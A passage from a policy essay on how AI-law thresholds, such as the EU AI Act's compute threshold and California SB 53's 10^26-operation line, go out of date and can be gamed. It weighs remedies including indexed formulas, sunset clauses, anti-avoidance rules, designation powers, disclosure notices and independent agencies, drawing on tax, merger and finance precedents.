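| Who proposes a change | The Commission | The Department of Technology, but a legislator must introduce a bill |
| Who must agree | Nobody, unless Parliament or the member states object | Both houses and the governor |
| Usual time to take effect | 3 to 6 months after adoption | About a year after the recommendation |
| Used by early December 2026? | Apparently not | No; first report due 1 January 2027 |

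If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, it improves about 2.4-fold in six months. A Californian correction would therefore be much more out of date than a European one by the time it took effect.

The Commission has not yet used its faster procedure. In July 2025 it planned to brief governments that September about updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). An internal note listed a review among the priorities for 2026 (reported in LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). It appears not to have proposed a delegated act since then,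 so nobody has had to block one.

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of agency reports, shows no early filing by the Department of Technology. The definitions may soon matter more, because in November 2026 the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If new standards bring heavier duties but keep the 10^26 threshold, developers will have more reason to stay below it.

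### Thresholds that adjust themselves

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, points out that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. A law can reduce this problem by including a formula that updates the number automatically. Since 2005, the value above which American companies must report a merger has risen with national income, from $50 million to $126.4 million in 2025. The exemption from the alternative minimum tax, a second income tax calculation meant for the rich, had no such formula until 2013, so Congress had to keep passing temporary fixes.

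A formula for AI is harder to choose. Suppose a law covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the past year's largest training run. If that run used 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 3 × 10^25. If one developer then trains a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and the law no longer covers new models between the two thresholds.

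At the earlier price of $140 million per 10^26 operations, the giant run would cost $2.8 billion, so nobody would do it just to move the threshold. But exaggerating the size of a run would cost almost nothing, and a developer could lawfully inflate the figure if the rules let it count the computation used to produce training data. The formula would also miss efficient models, because it tracks the size of training runs rather than what models can do.

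A threshold tied to ability would avoid that last problem. Suppose the law covers any model within 10 points of the best one on an index like Anthropic's. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, so the threshold would be 169.4. If regulators also counted Anthropic's unreleased November model, which scored 186.3, the threshold would rise to 176.3, and a rival's model that scored 172 would not be covered. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the index's tests. And they would not know before training a model whether the law would apply to it.

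In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise for the EU in which regulators and expert groups review the threshold at regular intervals. Such reviews are harder to game than a formula, but someone still has to act on them.

### Exemptions that expire

A sunset clause ends an exemption on a set date unless legislators renew it, so the exemption's defenders must pass a bill rather than just block one. The clause should also reduce the exemption's value. In the earlier example, an exemption that saves a firm $20 million a year is worth $200 million if it lasts forever. If it expires every two years and legislators renew it half the time, it is worth about $59 million. If they renew it 90% of the time, it is worth about $135 million.

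American tax breaks have been closer to the second case. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981, set it to expire after 1985, and renewed it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. In December 2014, Congress renewed about fifty expired tax breaks for that year only, so they expired again within two weeks of the president's signature.

Each deadline gave the holders a new reason to lobby and contribute to campaigns. In the example with 90% renewal, raising the chance of one renewal by ten percentage points is worth $13.5 million to the firm, and it gets the same opportunity two years later. The law professor Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that legislators benefit from this arrangement, much as Holcombe argued about privileges in general. Sunset clauses also make tax breaks look cheap. Official estimates cover ten years, so a break that costs $1 billion a year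 appears to cost $2 billion if it expires after two years and $10 billion if it is permanent.

Some tax breaks did expire for good. At the end of 2011, Congress let a credit for blending ethanol into petrol lapse, although it was worth almost $6 billion a year. Federal law already required fuel companies to use large amounts of ethanol, so farmers and distillers had less to lose.

A sunset clause seems most useful when an exemption's holders will need it less by the time it ends. The EU's indefinite exemption for existing high-risk systems is a reasonable candidate for one, because most suppliers will redesign their software within a few years. But a legislature can still move the date, as the EU did when it postponed its high-risk rules.

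### Catching what a threshold misses

A general anti-avoidance rule lets an authority disregard an arrangement that obeys the text of a law but was designed to defeat its purpose. The economic substance doctrine works this way in American tax law, and Canada has had a broader rule since 1988. Canadian courts ask whether a transaction produced a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer arranged it to get that benefit, and whether it abused the provisions it relied on.

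In 2021 Canada's Supreme Court let a Luxembourg company use a tax treaty to avoid Canadian tax on a gain of more than C$380 million, because it found no abuse of the treaty. Parliament strengthened the country's anti-avoidance rule in 2024. The rule can now apply when tax avoidance is one of a transaction's main purposes, and the taxpayer can owe a penalty.

The EU's Digital Markets Act already has a similar rule, which forbids large online platforms to split up their services to stay below the Act's thresholds. A clause like this in SB 53 could catch two companies that divide a training run so that neither counts as a frontier developer. It would not affect a company whose better algorithms let it train models with fewer than 10^26 operations, since that company is not evading the threshold.

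The power to designate models covers both cases because it does not depend on motive. The European Commission can designate AI models below the compute threshold, and its criteria include test results, the number of users and the tools a model can use. SB 53 gives no agency this power.

Designation has worked for platforms. In September 2023 the Commission began investigating whether the Digital Markets Act should cover iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, even though it did not meet the Act's numerical thresholds. The Commission designated iPadOS less than eight months later.

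An American attempt in finance went worse. In 2013 and 2014 a council of regulators designated four companies outside banking, including the insurer MetLife, for stricter supervision. MetLife sued, and a court overturned its designation in 2016. By the end of 2018 the council had released the other three. Designation puts the whole burden on one named company, which then has a strong reason to fight. The company does not always win, and one of the four, GE Capital, got off the list by selling most of its business, which also reduced the risk it posed.

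The Commission has not made designation a priority for AI. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that rules on the criteria for designation were among the items the Commission put aside for 2026. The Commission can still use the criteria in the Act, but without those rules, a company that challenges a designation will have more room to argue about what the criteria mean.

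### A simulation of firms learning a rule

When regulators update a rule, firms may adapt to the new version. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) tests this with a computer simulation. In each run, 80 artificial firms choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. They learn by trial and error which strategies are profitable, and copy profitable competitors. The simulation compares different kinds of rules, running each kind 30 times for 240 periods.

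| Rule | Firms just inside the legal limit | Consumer harm (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, never updated | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise, never updated | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise, updated when harm or clustering rises | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise, with anti-gaming design | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Making the rule precise led more firms to settle just inside the limit. Ordinary updates reduced harm a little but had no reliable effect on this clustering. The anti-gaming design makes audits partly random and adds an outcome check, which allows signs of harm to trigger a review even if a firm is within the limit. This design reduced both clustering and harm without increasing the expected number of audits. Most of the reduction in harm came from the outcome check. In a smaller set of runs, removing the check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised harm only to 0.179.

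This supports letting regulators act on what a product does as well as on which side of a line it falls. But the anti-gaming design only returned harm to about its level under the vague rule, and the share of firms using the simulation's main loophole strategy rose slightly, from 11.4% to 12.6%.

The numbers come from artificial firms, and He chose their costs and harms to make the mechanism visible, so the results cannot predict how real companies would behave. The model shows how firms might learn to get around a correction, but it leaves out lobbying, courts and political delay, so it does not show how they might prevent one.

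### Showing who uses an exemption

Regulators cannot sensibly correct an exemption if they do not know who relies on it. In 2001 the United States raised the deal value above which companies had to report a merger to the antitrust authorities from $15 million to $50 million. The economist Thomas Wollmann found in 2019 that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero and that more competitors merged.

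An AI law could exempt a developer from the main duties but still require a short notice. For example, anyone who uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model could be required to tell California the total and why the model is not covered. This would make the gap more visible and let legislators estimate what it is worth. The notice would take the developer a few hours, since it has to calculate the total anyway.

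A notice is useful only if the information in it is accurate. In an open letter, civil society groups and researchers complained that the EU's most demanding AI duties depend on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU itself to be able to check claims about computation and test results. Even accurate disclosure may not lead to a correction, as carried interest shows. A trade association could also use a public list of beneficiaries to find members to recruit.

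### Warning companies early

Early notice that an exemption will end is meant to keep companies from investing to qualify for it. Suppose a company can spend $10 million to redesign its product so that it qualifies for an exemption that saves $3 million a year. If the company expects the exemption to last forever, the savings are worth $30 million at a 10% discount rate, so it redesigns the product. If the law sets a three-year limit from the start, the savings are worth about $7.5 million, so the company doesn't make the investment and has none to defend when the exemption ends.

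Advance notice can also help governments remove an exemption that people already depend on. Britain slowly abolished its tax relief on mortgage interest, a benefit much like the American deduction. Governments kept the limit at £30,000 of borrowing from 1983 while house prices rose, cut the rate of relief in steps during the 1990s, and ended the relief in 2000. No single step cost a homeowner enough to provoke the kind of fight that American reformers faced.

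Announcing a rule change in advance can cause a rush to act under the old rule. In March 1988 the British government announced that from August, unmarried people buying a home together could no longer each claim the full tax relief on mortgage interest. Buyers hurried to beat the deadline, which added to a housing boom. Legislators can avoid this by applying a change to everything begun after the day they announce it, although companies then have no time to prepare.

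### An independent agency, or a divided industry

One of Callander's two proposals is for legislators to put an independent agency in charge of AI before the industry can turn its wealth into control over its own rules. They could create a new agency or clearly assign AI to an existing one, so that companies cannot look for the friendliest regulator. Opponents in the US Senate would then usually need 60 votes to overturn the arrangement.

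Callander admits that the industry might capture such an agency. One reason is that few people have the necessary expertise. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others on carrying out SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives companies' incident reports. These moves do not imply misconduct, but an AI agency would have to hire from the same small group as the companies it regulates.

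Callander offers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a model and asks how different finance might look if Congress had created it before the abuses of the 2000s. The bureau's later history is less encouraging. Congress had protected its director from dismissal without cause, but the Supreme Court removed that protection in 2020. In February 2025, the Trump administration ordered the staff to stop almost all work. The Senate's 60-vote requirement protected the law that created the bureau, but the president did not need to change that law to halt the bureau's work.

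The other proposal is to divide the industry so that no part has every source of political power. Regulators could, for example, keep the companies with the most money separate from those with many employees and a popular message. Callander hopes the parts would then compete in politics, and that their lobbying would reveal what they privately know about the technology, which would help legislators write better rules.

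The economist Luigi Zingales has made a similar argument about the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banks from investment banks. For decades the two industries and the insurers lobbied against each other. But the separation had gaps. In 1987 the Federal Reserve let affiliates of ordinary banks earn up to 5% of their revenue from restricted securities business. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996, and Congress repealed most of the separation in 1999.

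AI companies already oppose each other without being broken up. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI's president back rival election committees. Breaking the companies up would be a very large intervention just to keep a reporting threshold up to date. Of the two proposals, an agency with limited powers and a clear duty to review its rules seems more practical, although it needs protection from presidents as well as from companies.

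### Easy to tighten, easy to loosen

A regulator that can close a gap quickly can usually open one just as quickly, as the American government did with chip exports. In the EU, much of the pressure on the compute threshold has been to raise it. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Orrick describes California's yearly review as a response to "scope creep", so the review could also lead to narrower coverage.

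Raising a threshold is not always a concession to industry. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the heavier duties, but estimates suggest that hundreds of models will be trained with more than 10^25 operations within a few years. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has long warned about the technology's dangers, supported a revision.

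A simple calculation helps show when flexibility is worth the risk. Suppose a legislature has a 4% chance each year of closing an open gap, and a 2% chance of opening a closed one under pressure from industry. In the long run, the gap is open for 2 / (2 + 4), or a third, of the time. If an agency is ten times as likely to act in either direction, the chances are 40% and 20%. The gap is still open for a third of the time, but each opening lasts 2.5 years on average instead of 25.

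The result changes if technical progress also has a 20% chance each year of opening a gap, whoever is in charge. The gap is open 85% of the time under the legislature, 22 / (22 + 4), but only 50% of the time under the agency, 40 / (40 + 40). If industry has more influence over the agency, so that pressure has a 40% chance of opening the gap and the agency has only a 20% chance of closing it, the gap is open 75% of the time, 60 / (60 + 20). These figures are invented, but they suggest that flexibility is more valuable in AI than in a field where technology changes slowly, even if the agency is fairly easy to influence.

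Legislators can also allow changes in only one direction. American law forbids the Department of Energy to weaken its efficiency standards for appliances, and in 2004 a federal court stopped the department from relaxing a new standard for air conditioners. A ban on raising a compute threshold would be a mistake, though, because it would subject a growing number of ordinary models to rules meant for the most advanced ones. Legislators could instead require every change to preserve the rule's purpose, and let courts strike down any that do not.

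Companies also need some stability to invest. The American tax credit for wind power expired at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and each time new capacity fell by more than 70% the following year. Congress renewed the credit each time, but developers could not count on that. The economists Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis found in 2016 that uncertainty about policy goes along with lower investment in industries that depend heavily on government, such as defence and health care.

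This objection is stronger for some AI rules than for others. Chip limits can determine whether a product has any buyers, as Nvidia found with the H20. A machinery maker may need years to redesign and certify a product. A new reporting threshold matters much less to a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. If a training run takes 90 days, six months' notice gives a developer time to finish one run and plan the next under the new rule.

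Some conflict remains between keeping rules stable and keeping them correctable, because a company that is confident enough in the rules to build a data centre can also be confident enough to rely on a loophole. A law can limit this by fixing its purpose and review dates while leaving its numerical thresholds open to change. SB 53 does part of this by stating what its definitions are for and scheduling a yearly review, but the legislature is free to ignore the result.
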